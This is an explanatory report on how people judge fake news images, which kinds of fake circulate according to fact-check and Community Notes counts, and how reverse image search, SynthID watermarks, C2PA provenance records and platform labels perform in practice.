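Most people who see a fake news image judge it by eye, without using a detector or running a search. Some experiments test whether viewers can tell that a picture is altered or generated, and others test whether viewers believe the claim attached to it. A viewer can correctly judge that the photograph of the Hudson airliner is genuine and still believe that it shows flight MH370.

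### Ability and suspicion

Suppose two people each look at 100 fake and 100 genuine photographs. The first calls 66 of the fakes and 34 of the genuine photographs fake. The second calls 82 of the fakes and 54 of the genuine photographs fake. The second person is no better at telling the two apart, just more inclined to call any photograph fake.

Psychologists separate ability from suspicion with signal detection theory, which uses two numbers:

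d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the viewer's true positive rate and F is the viewer's false positive rate. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1 and 16 percent about −1. A d′ of 0 means the viewer is guessing. A positive c means the viewer is reluctant to say "fake", and a negative c means the viewer is inclined to say it. In the example, both viewers have a d′ of about 0.8, but c is 0 for the first and −0.5 for the second.

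### Edited photographs

In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017) showed 707 people ten photographs each, five of them edited. The edits whitened teeth or smoothed wrinkles, added or removed an object, bent a structure, put a shadow on the wrong side, or combined all of these. Viewers identified 60 percent of the edited photographs and accepted 72 percent of the originals (sensitivity d′ = 0.80). They leaned slightly towards trusting a photograph (c = 0.16).

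Viewers who called a photograph edited then had to click on the altered part in a grid of nine squares. They found 45 percent of the edits, compared with 24 percent for random clicks. In a second experiment, 659 people had to click on every photograph, even if they had noticed nothing wrong. Their d′, a measure of how well they told edited photographs from originals, was only 0.56, but they found 56 percent of the edits, compared with 17 percent for random clicks. People may therefore be better at finding the altered part of a photograph than at deciding whether it has one. But Nightingale and colleagues point out that viewers may never click on some squares, such as empty sky, so the random-click figures may understate how often people would find an edit by guessing.

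Viewers detected physically impossible edits more easily than plausible ones, but they located false shadows no more often than whitened teeth. *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019) reports seven experiments with a similar result. Viewers did better when the errors were larger, but they still performed poorly.

None of these photographs came with a news story, so viewers could not ask whether the scene made sense. Asking that might have helped people spot the fake photograph of Putin, which showed him sitting at Britain's place at the table.

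AI edits are even harder to spot. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed a Microsoft online quiz in which some pictures were real photographs with one object replaced by an AI-generated version of the same thing. Players recognised the edited pictures less than half the time. But replacing a dog with a similar dog leaves little to notice, and a forger would usually want a bigger change.

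### Generated pictures

In 2022 Nightingale and Farid found that people often could not tell GAN faces from real ones and rated the GAN faces as more trustworthy (cited in Kim and Kim, 2026, *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*). Two years later, players of the Microsoft quiz still recognised fewer than half of the GAN faces as fake. Roca and colleagues suggest that this is because the faces look like amateur snapshots, while people associate AI with a polished studio style.

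About 12,500 players made about 287,000 judgements in the quiz during one week in August 2024. They were right 62 percent of the time. About two thirds of the pictures were AI-generated, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 68 percent. The players still did better than guessing, because they called generated pictures AI more often than they called real ones AI. The three pictures that fooled the most people were all genuine. Only 12.6 percent of answers about the hardest, a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan, were correct.

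*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, with nearly 750,000 judgements from 50,444 people. For its main phase, the researchers made more than 3,000 pictures with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion and kept the 450 most convincing. Viewers correctly identified 76 percent of these and 74 percent of the real photographs. Those figures leave out pictures that more than 90 percent of viewers got right, so the full set was somewhat easier. Among the generated pictures of people, close-up portraits were the hardest to spot, at 72.7 percent, probably because a plain pose and blurred background leave few details for a generator to get wrong.

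Kim and Kim tested newer generators, ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people each judged 20 portraits, which were either real photographs or pictures from these generators. They were right 85.2 percent of the time on average. On phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or about 24 points between ages 20 and 60. On computers, where faces appear larger, it fell by about 0.2 points per year of age. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which reanalyses the data, reports accuracy of 80.4 percent on the ChatGPT portraits and 88.9 percent on those from Imagen.

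The table compares the main results. The last three d′ values are rough because they come from the overall percentages rather than each viewer's answers.

| Experiment | Pictures | Fakes caught | Genuine accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and colleagues, first | Edited photographs | 60% | 72% | 0.80 |
| Nightingale and colleagues, second | Edited photographs | 65% | 58% | 0.56 |
| Roca and colleagues | Mixed subjects, generators up to 2024 | 63% | about 60% | about 0.6 |
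| Kamali and colleagues | People, diffusion models of 2024 | 76% | 74% | about 1.3 |
| Kim and Kim | Portraits, generators of 2025 | 85% | 86% | about 2.1 |

The last column does not prove that people are getting better at spotting generated pictures. Kim and Kim used only portraits, took all the real ones from a single collection, and used two generators whose pictures many people had already seen. Viewers who relied on skin texture or a painting-like look did better than others.

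Other tests suggest the opposite. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) chose difficult Midjourney pictures, and 165 users were right only 54 percent of the time. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that American adults recognise about 71 percent of pictures from early Midjourney models but 54 percent from models released since 2025. That drop is large, but recognising 54 percent of AI pictures is no better than chance only if people also call about 54 percent of real photographs AI.

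How someone chooses the pictures probably matters as much as which generator they use. A forger needs only one good picture and can throw away the failures. The 85 percent figure is therefore a fair guide to ordinary AI portraits of mid-2025, but too optimistic for a fake selected to deceive.

Training helps people tell real photographs from fakes, at least for a while. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a short course raised 32 analysts' accuracy by 9 percentage points, from 72 percent. Accuracy on real photographs rose by 14.2 points, so most of the gain came from analysts mistaking fewer of them for fakes. With so few analysts, the true gain on real photographs could be from about 1 to 28 points.

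Researchers at the Australian National University (ANU) trained people to judge faces by six characteristics, and some reached "near-perfect accuracy", according to Yildirim's *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (2026). Faces are a narrow test, though, because a news picture may show a crowd or a burning building. People also tend to overrate their skill. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports this overconfidence in a study of 125 people, 36 of whom were exceptionally good at recognising faces.

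### Real pictures with false stories

In the NewsCLIPpings test, people without a search engine recognised only 35 percent of the mismatched pairs. If they accepted 96 percent of the true ones, as their overall score implies, d′ was about 1.4 and c about 1.1. They distinguished true pairs from mismatched ones about as well as viewers in the largest AI experiment distinguished photographs from generated pictures, but they were far more reluctant to say that something was wrong.

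*Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a university competition in which some participants wrote fake stories with chatbots and others judged them. The judges recognised 75 percent of the fake stories that had AI pictures and about 65 percent of those that had real photographs. This fits the idea that a real photograph makes a false story more believable, but the evidence is weak. Only 12 stories had AI pictures, so one more mistake would have lowered the 75 percent to 67.

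There is better evidence that a picture makes a claim more believable. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) summarises experiments in which people were more inclined to believe trivia statements when a photograph accompanied them, even though the photograph was no evidence for the statement. Adding pictures to news headlines made both true and false headlines seem more accurate. In signal detection terms, the picture shifts people towards belief without helping them tell true from false.

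Altered pictures can also change what people remember. Nightingale and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw doctored images came to remember events that never happened, such as a childhood balloon ride or meeting Bugs Bunny at Disneyland. Bugs Bunny is a Warner Brothers character, so nobody could have met him there.

### Labels on AI pictures

A label such as "AI-generated" describes how a picture was made, but viewers can't tell from it whether the claim is true, because a true report can carry an AI illustration and a false one can carry a real photograph. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether viewers make this distinction.

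In one experiment, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union saw 24 posts and judged whether each claim was true. The posts paired AI or human-made pictures with true or false claims, with six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels, and another saw every AI picture labelled. In a third group, a third of the posts wrongly had or lacked a label.

Participants rejected false claims with AI pictures slightly more often when the picture had a label (84.9 percent of the time) than when it had none (82.1 percent). The labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. Belief in true claims with human-made pictures did not change measurably. People seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false, and a missing label as a sign that it was true.

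Overall, d′ for telling true claims from false ones was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The difference is small and barely significant, so the safe conclusion is that labels did not improve judgement. Participants were sceptical in all three groups. The value of c, which is positive when people are reluctant to believe claims, was 0.47. This corresponds to believing roughly 41 percent of true claims and 24 percent of false ones.

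The true claims with AI pictures were somewhat artificial, because Höltervennhoff and colleagues made them by rewriting the captions of false posts. The effect on human-made pictures doesn't depend on those posts and is more worrying for news. On a platform that labels AI pictures, the Hudson airliner photograph would never get a label, which could make the MH370 story more convincing.

Labels that address the claim may work better than labels that describe how the image was made. Kamali and colleagues cite research in which the label "potentially misleading" reduced people's stated willingness to share a post more than "AI-generated" did. But someone has to check the claim before applying that label properly.

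About three quarters of viewers who saw AI labels wanted them on real platforms. In the group where every label was correct, 67 percent still said they had noticed unlabeled AI pictures, so they probably suspected real photographs of being AI-generated.

### Conversations with an AI system

In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 80 people to judge news headlines with pictures, then discuss each one with the chatbot GPT-4o for three rounds. Accuracy rose from about 60 to about 90 percent. When participants judged new headlines and pictures without the chatbot, their accuracy was back at 60 percent.

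The chatbot's advantage came largely from searching the web. In the researchers' preliminary tests, it judged every item correctly when given both the picture and search results for the headline, but only 43 percent when given the picture alone. So it mostly gave people the answer, and they had little reason to learn a method from it.

In a month-long follow-up with 67 people, the chatbot again helped immediately, with accuracy 21 percent higher during the conversations. But by the fourth week, participants judged new items 15.3 percent less accurately without the chatbot than they had at the start. Relying on it may have weakened their own judgement, although each unaided test included only four new items, so individual scores are very coarse. The researchers had also removed six items that the chatbot got wrong. Outside the laboratory, a chatbot can be confidently wrong and mislead the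 people who trust it.

### Quizzes and news feeds

Nearly all these experiments told viewers that fakes might be present, which makes people suspicious. Participants in Kamali and colleagues' experiment began by calling 63 percent of pictures fake, though the site did not balance real and generated pictures in its early months. The bias shrank after a few images. The judges in the university competition also tended to call real stories fake, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the warning. A quiz can measure d′ fairly well, but c depends on the instructions, so these experiments don't show that people are as suspicious in their usual feeds.

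In the first experiment on edited photographs, the typical viewer spent about 30 seconds on each picture, whereas people on social media usually spend only a few seconds on a post. Matthew Groh, one of the researchers behind the largest experiment, told Kellogg Insight in *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* that someone scrolling might miss a fake that they would catch by looking closely.

In other ways the quizzes make the task too hard. They usually remove the account name, the replies and the surrounding news, and some forbid searching, as when the competition's judges could not use the internet. A reader with a minute to spare can run a reverse image search, and the airliner in the Hudson is much easier to identify that way than by eye.

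## Counts of which kinds circulate

Nobody has a random sample of the pictures people see in their feeds. The available counts all start from pictures that a professional fact-checker or an X user writing a Community Note had already objected to. They show which kinds of fake these people deal with and roughly how the mix has changed, but the percentages depend heavily on who objected and on which total the researchers used as the denominator.

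### Fact checks up to 2023

For *AMMEBA*, Dufour and colleagues collected 135,838 English-language fact checks from 166 websites, with the most coming from Snopes and PolitiFact. A few go back to the 1990s, but most date from after 2016. A team of 83 raters in India and the United States labelled them until November 2023, so the results are now out of date.

The results on pictures are based on fewer claims. Raters first decided whether each false claim depended on a picture, video or recording, and about 80 percent did. They then examined an image only if the fact check linked to a working copy of the original post. This left two sets of claims paired with images, one of 32,320 and one of 14,282.

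In these sets, misleading context was the most common kind at every date with enough data. Images that only carried a false text came second, and altered or synthesised pictures came third. This order matches the effort involved, since a false caption requires no work on the picture. In more than half of the misleading-context cases, someone had typed the false caption onto the image, so people could pass it on without writing anything.

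AI images made up a tiny share even of altered pictures until about spring 2023. By November they were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits. Fact-checkers had also become more interested in them. Dufour and colleagues measured this interest by the average number of fact checks per image, which spiked for AI images in early 2023, when many sites checked the picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket. The researchers removed duplicates so that such pictures would not inflate the AI share.

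### Notes on X

CONVEX covers a later period and a single platform. Chrysidis and colleagues started with 1.8 million Community Notes that marked a post as misleading, written between January 2021 and January 2026. They kept the notes that mentioned a picture or video and whose posts were still online. Of the 66,135 notes about images, 60.2 percent concerned miscaptioned pictures, 23.3 percent edited ones and 16.3 percent AI-generated ones.

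Software assigned these labels using a vision-language model's verdicts and keywords in the notes. Keywords alone would have missed many AI images, because about 40 percent of the notes on them did not use a phrase such as "AI-generated" or name an AI tool.

The researchers checked 100 posts of each kind and found that 9 percent of the AI labels, 5 percent of the edited labels and 8 percent of the miscaptioned labels were wrong. The AI share would be about 21 percent if every mislabeled image in the other two groups were AI-generated, and about 15 percent if none were. Errors at these rates would not change the order of the three kinds, but the rates are rough because the samples were small.

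The percentages are shares of notes, and a post can have several. Miscaptioned posts averaged 1.89 notes and AI posts 1.78, so counting posts instead would raise the AI share only to about 17 percent. A note is one user's opinion until enough others have rated it, and raters reached agreement on a note for only about 30 percent of the image posts.

The number of images labelled AI-generated rose from 1,524 in 2023 to 3,822 in 2024 and 5,520 in 2025. Part of the first increase is probably because X introduced notes on images only around May 2023. The monthly number of edited images stayed fairly stable, and miscaptioned images remained the largest group.

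### How far the pictures spread

To compare how often each kind goes viral, Chrysidis and colleagues added up each post's reposts, likes and replies. They called a post viral if its total was in the top 1 percent for that month among posts with the same medium. Their measure for a kind of picture, c, is

V(c) = share of c among viral posts / share of c among all posts

If AI images made up 16 percent of a month's posts and 25 percent of its viral ones, V would be 25/16, or 1.56. V does average 1.56 for AI images, 1.02 for edited images and 0.91 for miscaptioned ones.

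AI images were therefore overrepresented among viral posts, but they did not make up most of them. Applying these averages to the overall mix gives a viral group that is about a quarter AI-generated and more than half miscaptioned. The top 1 percent is only about 10 to 20 image posts in an average month, so one or two posts can change the monthly figure a lot.

The measure covers only posts that received a note. An AI picture that few people see may not bother anyone enough to prompt a note, while a false caption about a politician may get one from an opponent even if it hardly spreads. That would make AI images look more viral than they are.

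Miscaptioned posts had more reposts and replies relative to their likes than AI posts did. Chrysidis and colleagues take this as a sign that false captions start arguments while people simply like AI pictures, although some of the replies may be corrections.

### How soon notes arrive

| Kind of image | Median hours to first note | Posts with an agreed note | Notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
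| Miscaptioned | 9.4 | 28.4% | 66.8% |
| Edited | 8.5 | 30.4% | 70.5% |
| AI-generated | 11.7 | 30.5% | 69.4% |

The last column presumably leaves out notes that raters had not agreed on. X shows a note under a post only after raters who usually disagree have found it helpful, so readers wait longer for the first correction than the hours listed in the table. By then the post may have reached most of its audience.

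Chrysidis and colleagues conclude that AI content gets its first note later than other content but that raters reach agreement on it more quickly. For images, the data support the first claim but barely support the second. Raters agreed about AI images no more often than about edited ones, and only 2 percentage points more often than about miscaptioned ones. The paper measures speed by the number of notes written before one succeeded (1.41 for AI images and 1.47 for miscaptioned ones), not in hours. The evidence for quicker agreement comes mainly from videos, where raters reached agreement on 36.2 percent of AI posts and about 30 percent of the others.

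### The same platform with finer categories

Borenstein and colleagues also used Community Notes, but with 25 categories instead of three. Their 26,979 posts are in seven languages and include any post with a picture, even if the note was only about the text. They dropped notes that raters had found unhelpful. A vision-language model then chose the main way each post misled.

The most common category was a slanted use of a picture, as in the Clinton case, with more than 7,000 posts, or about a quarter. One post used a headline about the AI app DeepSeek being blocked in Italy and some other countries as proof of a ban on all Apple and Google devices. Merely decorative pictures came second, and pictures of the wrong person, place, time or event came third, although these are what most people mean by a photograph out of context.

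This does not really contradict CONVEX. Software limited to the labels miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated most likely put a slanted headline or chart under miscaptioned. If so, the 60.2 percent includes many pictures whose origin nobody disputes.

Two of the researchers judged 79.3 percent of a sample of the model's labels correct, so small differences between categories mean little. The gap between X and professional fact checks is larger. When Borenstein and colleagues applied their categories to 3,629 items from *AMMEBA*, images linked to the wrong person, place, time or event were the most common by a wide margin. Decorative images were rarer than on X because the sample contained only images that played an active part in the false claim, but this does not explain why slanted images were no longer the most common. Fact-checkers may prefer claims they can settle, and a wrong date is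 easier to settle than a slanted reading.

The mix also varies with language and subject. Japanese posts included many false earthquake predictions, which count as slanted, while Portuguese posts were more often about sport and celebrities, with decorative pictures. Pictures from the wrong place or time were especially common in posts about wars, and AI images in posts about technology and science.

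### European and British fact checks

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network, publishes a monthly AI share based on a questionnaire it sends to its member fact-checkers. It has 55 of them, according to an interview with the EESC, an EU advisory body, and between 32 and 35 supplied the figures for each month in the table. The denominator is all the fact-checking articles those organisations published that month, whether about a picture, a video, a recording or a written rumour.

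| Month | Articles | About AI content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| January 2026 | 1,633 | 325 | 20% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| April 2026 | 1,644 | 236 | 14% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

The October figure was a record at the time, according to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025). NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025) reports the same figure. Three months later the share had risen to 20 percent. EDMO's *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026) links the rise to Maduro's capture and to protests in several countries.

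The March peak came with the war on Iran, which was the subject of 39 percent of that month's articles, according to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026). EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026) suggests that the fall in April came because there was no comparable new crisis and because OpenAI had closed its video app Sora.

In May the share dropped again, to about 11 percent. It then recovered as AI videos of football fans became popular, according to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026). The latest figure, in EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026), followed another drop in August. Over eleven months the share rose from 12 to 15 percent, with a temporary increase in the first quarter of 2026.

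EDMO's explanations are plausible but untested. Dufour and colleagues compared a series of major events with their own data and found little evidence that events changed the proportions of each kind of fake, though their comparison ended before AI images were common. EDMO counts articles, so a fake that ten organisations debunk can count ten times. A single viral AI picture could therefore raise the share of AI images in EDMO's count, just as the picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket raised the number of checks per image in 2023.

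Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, report that 24 percent of all the checks the British fact-checker Full Fact published from January 2025 to March 2026 involved confirmed or suspected AI content. The same study done a year earlier would have found 8 percent.

The 24 percent includes cases where AI was only suspected. Of the study's 112 articles, 33 stated without reservation that AI was involved, and another 13 said "almost certainly" or something close to it. If these 112 articles make up the 24 percent, the certain cases are about 7 percent of Full Fact's output, or about 10 percent with the nearly certain ones included. The threefold growth may still be real if fact-checkers were about as cautious in the earlier year.

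### Why the percentages have no common scale

| Count | Share of what | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Notes on image posts on X, 2021 to January 2026 | 16.3% |
| EDMO | European fact-checking articles on any subject, September 2026 | 15% |
| Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues | Full Fact's checks on any subject, January 2025 to March 2026 | 24%, including suspected cases |

The first two figures are similar only by coincidence. Many of EDMO's articles concern a quotation or a statistic with no picture. If 80 percent of its September articles had concerned pictures, video or sound, as in *AMMEBA*, the AI share of those would be 19 percent instead of 15. The 80 percent comes from older, English-language checks, so this calculation only illustrates how much the share depends on which articles are counted. The share for still pictures also cannot be calculated from EDMO's total.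 In *AMMEBA*, video began to overtake images in 2022 and featured in more than 60 percent of the media-based claims by late 2023. AI video has become much easier to make since then.

Fact-checkers' choices about what to check and publish also affect the numbers. Full Fact gives priority to claims that are spreading widely, could do harm or offer a useful lesson, and to posts that Facebook and Instagram users have flagged. It often drops investigations that end without a clear answer. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues warn that this limits what anyone can infer about false information in general.

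This selection favours fakes that someone can prove. In 13 of the 112 British cases, the content carried a Google watermark that only special software could read. As more companies add such marks, fact-checkers will be able to confirm more suspected AI fakes, so the AI count could rise even if the number of AI fakes stayed the same.

A small group of enthusiasts does most of the selecting on X. Earlier research cited by Chrysidis and colleagues found that the most active tenth of contributors wrote about 58 percent of the notes. Some of them rely on chatbots, and notes on images mentioned Grok, X's own chatbot, more than any other AI system, often with a link to one of its replies. A version of Grok wrongly flagged 21 percent of the genuine pictures in the detector test on CONVEX, so some real photographs may have been counted as AI images because contributors relied on a chatbot.

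Counts miss posts that platforms or users have already deleted, and CONVEX lacks such posts from X. Dufour and colleagues found that links in fact checks stopped working fastest just after publication, and they expect the most harmful posts to disappear more often than harmless ones. If a platform deleted tampered photographs quickly but left AI pictures up, a count would overstate the share of its fake images made with AI.

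### Has AI displaced the older methods?

Across the counts, AI pictures were rare among recognised fakes before 2023 and are now a substantial minority. They have not been a majority in any count. In CONVEX, miscaptioned pictures outnumbered AI ones by nearly four to one over the whole period. The gap was probably narrower in 2025, but miscaptioned pictures were still the largest group. EDMO's AI share has not stayed above 20 percent, even with video included.

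In CONVEX, the number of edited images held steady while the number of AI images grew, which suggests that AI added to the supply rather than displacing photo editing. Borenstein and colleagues found that fake images, including AI output and forged documents, were about as common as manipulated ones.

Major news events attract both AI-generated material and real footage taken out of context. Three of the four false stories that EDMO lists as the most widespread in January 2026 involved both.

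The counts miss both AI pictures and false captions that nobody recognised, and none shows which kind is missed more often. The best argument that they understate AI's share is that newer generators make fewer mistakes, so their pictures are harder to recognise. For AI images to have equalled miscaptioned ones in CONVEX, note writers would have had to overlook about 73 percent of the AI images while catching every miscaptioned picture.

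## Field evidence on the tools in use

Fact-checkers in 2026 rely mostly on free public tools and usually start with a search. A search takes a minute and may settle the case by turning up an older copy of the picture, while a detector's score still needs interpreting.

### Searching for the original

In September 2026 an X user posted a portrait of Melania Trump next to one of Caitlyn Jenner to show how alike they looked. Lead Stories checked each portrait separately with Google Lens, a reverse image search tool (*FAKE Caitlyn Jenner Image Used In Melania Trump Comparison*, 2026).

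The first search for the Trump half did not find the source, but some results showed more of Donald Trump's face at the edge of the frame. Those led to a Reuters photograph of the couple at Washington National Cathedral on 21 January 2025. The checker laid the X version over the original in Photoshop and found that someone had cropped it, blurred it slightly and strengthened the colours, but had not significantly changed her face.

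The search for the Jenner half found only social media posts, with no copy in a newspaper or photo archive. A hidden watermark from OpenAI's tools was the evidence that it was fake. The watermark alone could also mean that someone had run a real photograph through ChatGPT, but the search made that less likely, because a real portrait of a celebrity would probably have appeared in a newspaper or archive.

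Published fact checks make reverse image search look more reliable than it is. Dufour and colleagues had raters record whether each fact check of an image mentioned a reverse image search and whether the search had succeeded. Nearly all the searches mentioned had succeeded. Dufour and colleagues suspect a "file-drawer effect", in which checkers leave out searches that found nothing. If checkers searched for 100 pictures, found 40 and wrote only about those 40, their articles would show a 100% success rate.

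The raters also noted whether fact checks of altered or generated pictures showed the unaltered original. The share that did fell over time, most clearly in 2023, when AI images were becoming more common. Dufour and colleagues think AI images, which have no such original, may explain part of the decline, but their data end too early to show whether the decline continued.

When the International Center for Journalists surveyed reporters and their managers around the world in 2017, just 11 percent of the roughly 2,700 respondents used tools for verifying social media content. The survey took place years before the public could check a picture for an AI watermark, and fact-checking sites probably use verification tools much more than the average newsroom does.

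### How a hidden watermark works

A simple watermark adds 1 to some pixel values and subtracts 1 from others, following a secret pattern that looks random. The change is too small to see. To read the mark, a program subtracts the local average from each pixel, multiplies the result by +1 or −1 according to the pattern, and averages the products. In an unmarked picture the products mostly cancel, so the average is close to 0. In a marked picture it is close to 1. If pixels typically differ from their surroundings by 10, the average over 10,000 unmarked pixels would be about 0.1 away from 0, so a result of 1 would almost never happen by chance.

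Google trained neural networks to write and read its SynthID watermark, so the mark does not depend on one fixed pattern. The detector still looks for a known signal spread across the pixels, so the mark can survive when a platform deletes the file's metadata.

OpenAI has attached signed metadata to its images since 2024. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced on 19 May that the company was adding SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. The metadata can hold more information, but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI's public verification tool checks uploaded files for both.

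According to OpenAI, the tool looks only for signals that a file "was processed by OpenAI tools". Such files include real photographs edited with ChatGPT.

If the tool finds no mark, the result is inconclusive. The picture could come from a generator that adds no mark, or from ChatGPT before May 2026. The mark could also have been lost by accident, as probably happened to some copies of the Maduro picture, or someone could have removed it.

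If a checker receives 100 suspicious pictures, of which 50 are generated and 30 of those carry a readable mark, then 20 of the 70 pictures without a readable mark are generated. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance from 50 to 29 percent that a picture is generated. Even if 45 of the 50 carried a readable mark, 9 percent of the unmarked pictures would be generated.

### A real photograph with an AI watermark

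This calculation assumes that no genuine photograph carries a mark. On 28 November 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, posted a picture on X of himself and his father watching the Michigan–Ohio State football game on television. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tool found a SynthID watermark in the picture.

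Khanna answered questions about the picture the next day. "Yes I used AI to blur some family photos," he wrote, saying he wanted to protect his family's privacy. He posted what he said was the original, with only those family photos blocked out. He added that a vent in the room really did look the way it did in the picture, presumably because some people had taken it for an AI mistake.

Lead Stories ran the second picture through the same tool, which found no watermark. A commercial detector, Hive, rated it "not likely to contain AI-generated or deepfake content". Lead Stories then published the two versions one above the other so readers could compare them.

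The explanation for the watermark comes from Khanna himself and is stated a little more firmly in the headline than the evidence allows. The lack of a watermark on the second version proves little by itself. But two other facts support his explanation. Many AI editors redraw the whole picture, so a request to blur some frames on a wall could put a watermark on the rest of the image, and he produced a matching version quickly. The blur also has no bearing on the post's claim that he and his father were watching the game, so it would not count as a manipulation under the rule that Dufour and colleagues used.

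A day after that fact check, Lead Stories published one with the opposite verdict. The picture, posted on 30 November, showed an airport security agent in a face-covering veil scanning a passenger. *FAKE Photo Shows TSA Agent In Face-Covering Veil Scanning Passenger At Airport* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tool again found a SynthID watermark and Hive rated the picture 99.2 percent likely to be AI-generated.

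The watermark result was the same for both pictures, so the verdicts had to depend on other evidence. The veil picture had a sign that read "Welcome to United States of America", without "the". The sign suggests a hall for people entering the country, where border officers work, but the agent was supposedly from the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers before flights. Her shoulder patch was illegible. Blurring a private detail would not explain these mistakes, and the article mentions no clean version from the person who posted the picture.

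In both articles, Lead Stories wrote that the watermark indicated OpenAI's tools had "created" the image. The Khanna case shows that "processed" is the safer word. It also shows why checkers should contact the person who posted a picture, since only Khanna could explain the edit and supply the other version. Contacting the poster helps much less if the account is anonymous or the person lies.

### Provenance records

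Watermarks mostly identify pictures that AI tools have made or changed. A provenance record can also help show that a photograph is genuine. The leading standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose work grew out of projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. Users may know its records as Content Credentials.

The process can start in the camera. When someone takes a picture, the camera writes a few statements, such as the time and the device, and computes a hash, a short code that changes if the data it was computed from changes. It then signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but forging it requires the secret key. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, as the first consumer camera to do this.

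If the photographer then crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a signed record that lists the crop and refers back to the camera's record. A newspaper editor can trace the picture from the sensor to the final file. AI generators can also attach a record that identifies the picture as made by a model.

A valid signature shows that the statements have not changed since someone signed them, but a dishonest or badly designed signer could still sign a false statement. The coalition therefore certifies the products that write and read records, and the authorities that issue certificates for the keys, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises the standard because its check leaves out some parts of the file, which someone could change without breaking the signature. It also says that advocates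 have sometimes overstated what the technology can do, since the standard was not designed to determine authenticity.

Records are part of a file's metadata, so a screenshot or an upload to most platforms removes them. An honest photographer's picture can therefore reach a fact-checker without a record. According to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), a missing record could become a reason for suspicion only if people attached records to all content, real or synthetic. People are far from doing so.

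### A true record under a false caption

Even a complete and accurate provenance record doesn't verify a caption that someone adds later. If the camera that photographed Hillary Clinton on the stairs in 2016 had signed the picture, the record could have confirmed the date, the place and the lack of editing, but it could not have shown whether the claim about her health was true.

A record would help more with the photograph of the airliner in the Hudson, because a signed date in January 2009 would rule out MH370. But the copy in the hoax would have to include the record, and someone would have to open it and compare the date with the caption. A viewer who saw only a badge showing that a camera took the picture might trust the MH370 story more.

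A camera can also add a genuine signature to a photograph of a staged scene or of a fake picture on a screen. Dufour and colleagues found that images showing a screen were uncommon and becoming rarer, but their data predate the wide use of signing cameras, which could give forgers a reason to photograph screens.

### Do platforms show the signals?

Most people never upload a picture to a verification tool, so they benefit from marks and records only if a platform reads them and displays a label. Since 2025, several independent audits have tested whether platforms do this, mostly by posting AI content and checking for labels.

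Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms in the autumn of 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools on 21 September and checked for labels 24 hours later.

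| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 files |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the two audits used different tools and the second had only one image or video of each type per tool. But Instagram's improvement is probably real, because in September it labelled the test images from Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose images it had mostly missed in March. The three platforms that accepted still pictures labelled them in 16 of 27 cases.

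In September, free tools could detect a standard signal in 15 of the 17 files, so most of the failures were avoidable. TikTok did not label the ChatGPT picture, although the file held both a signed record and a watermark.

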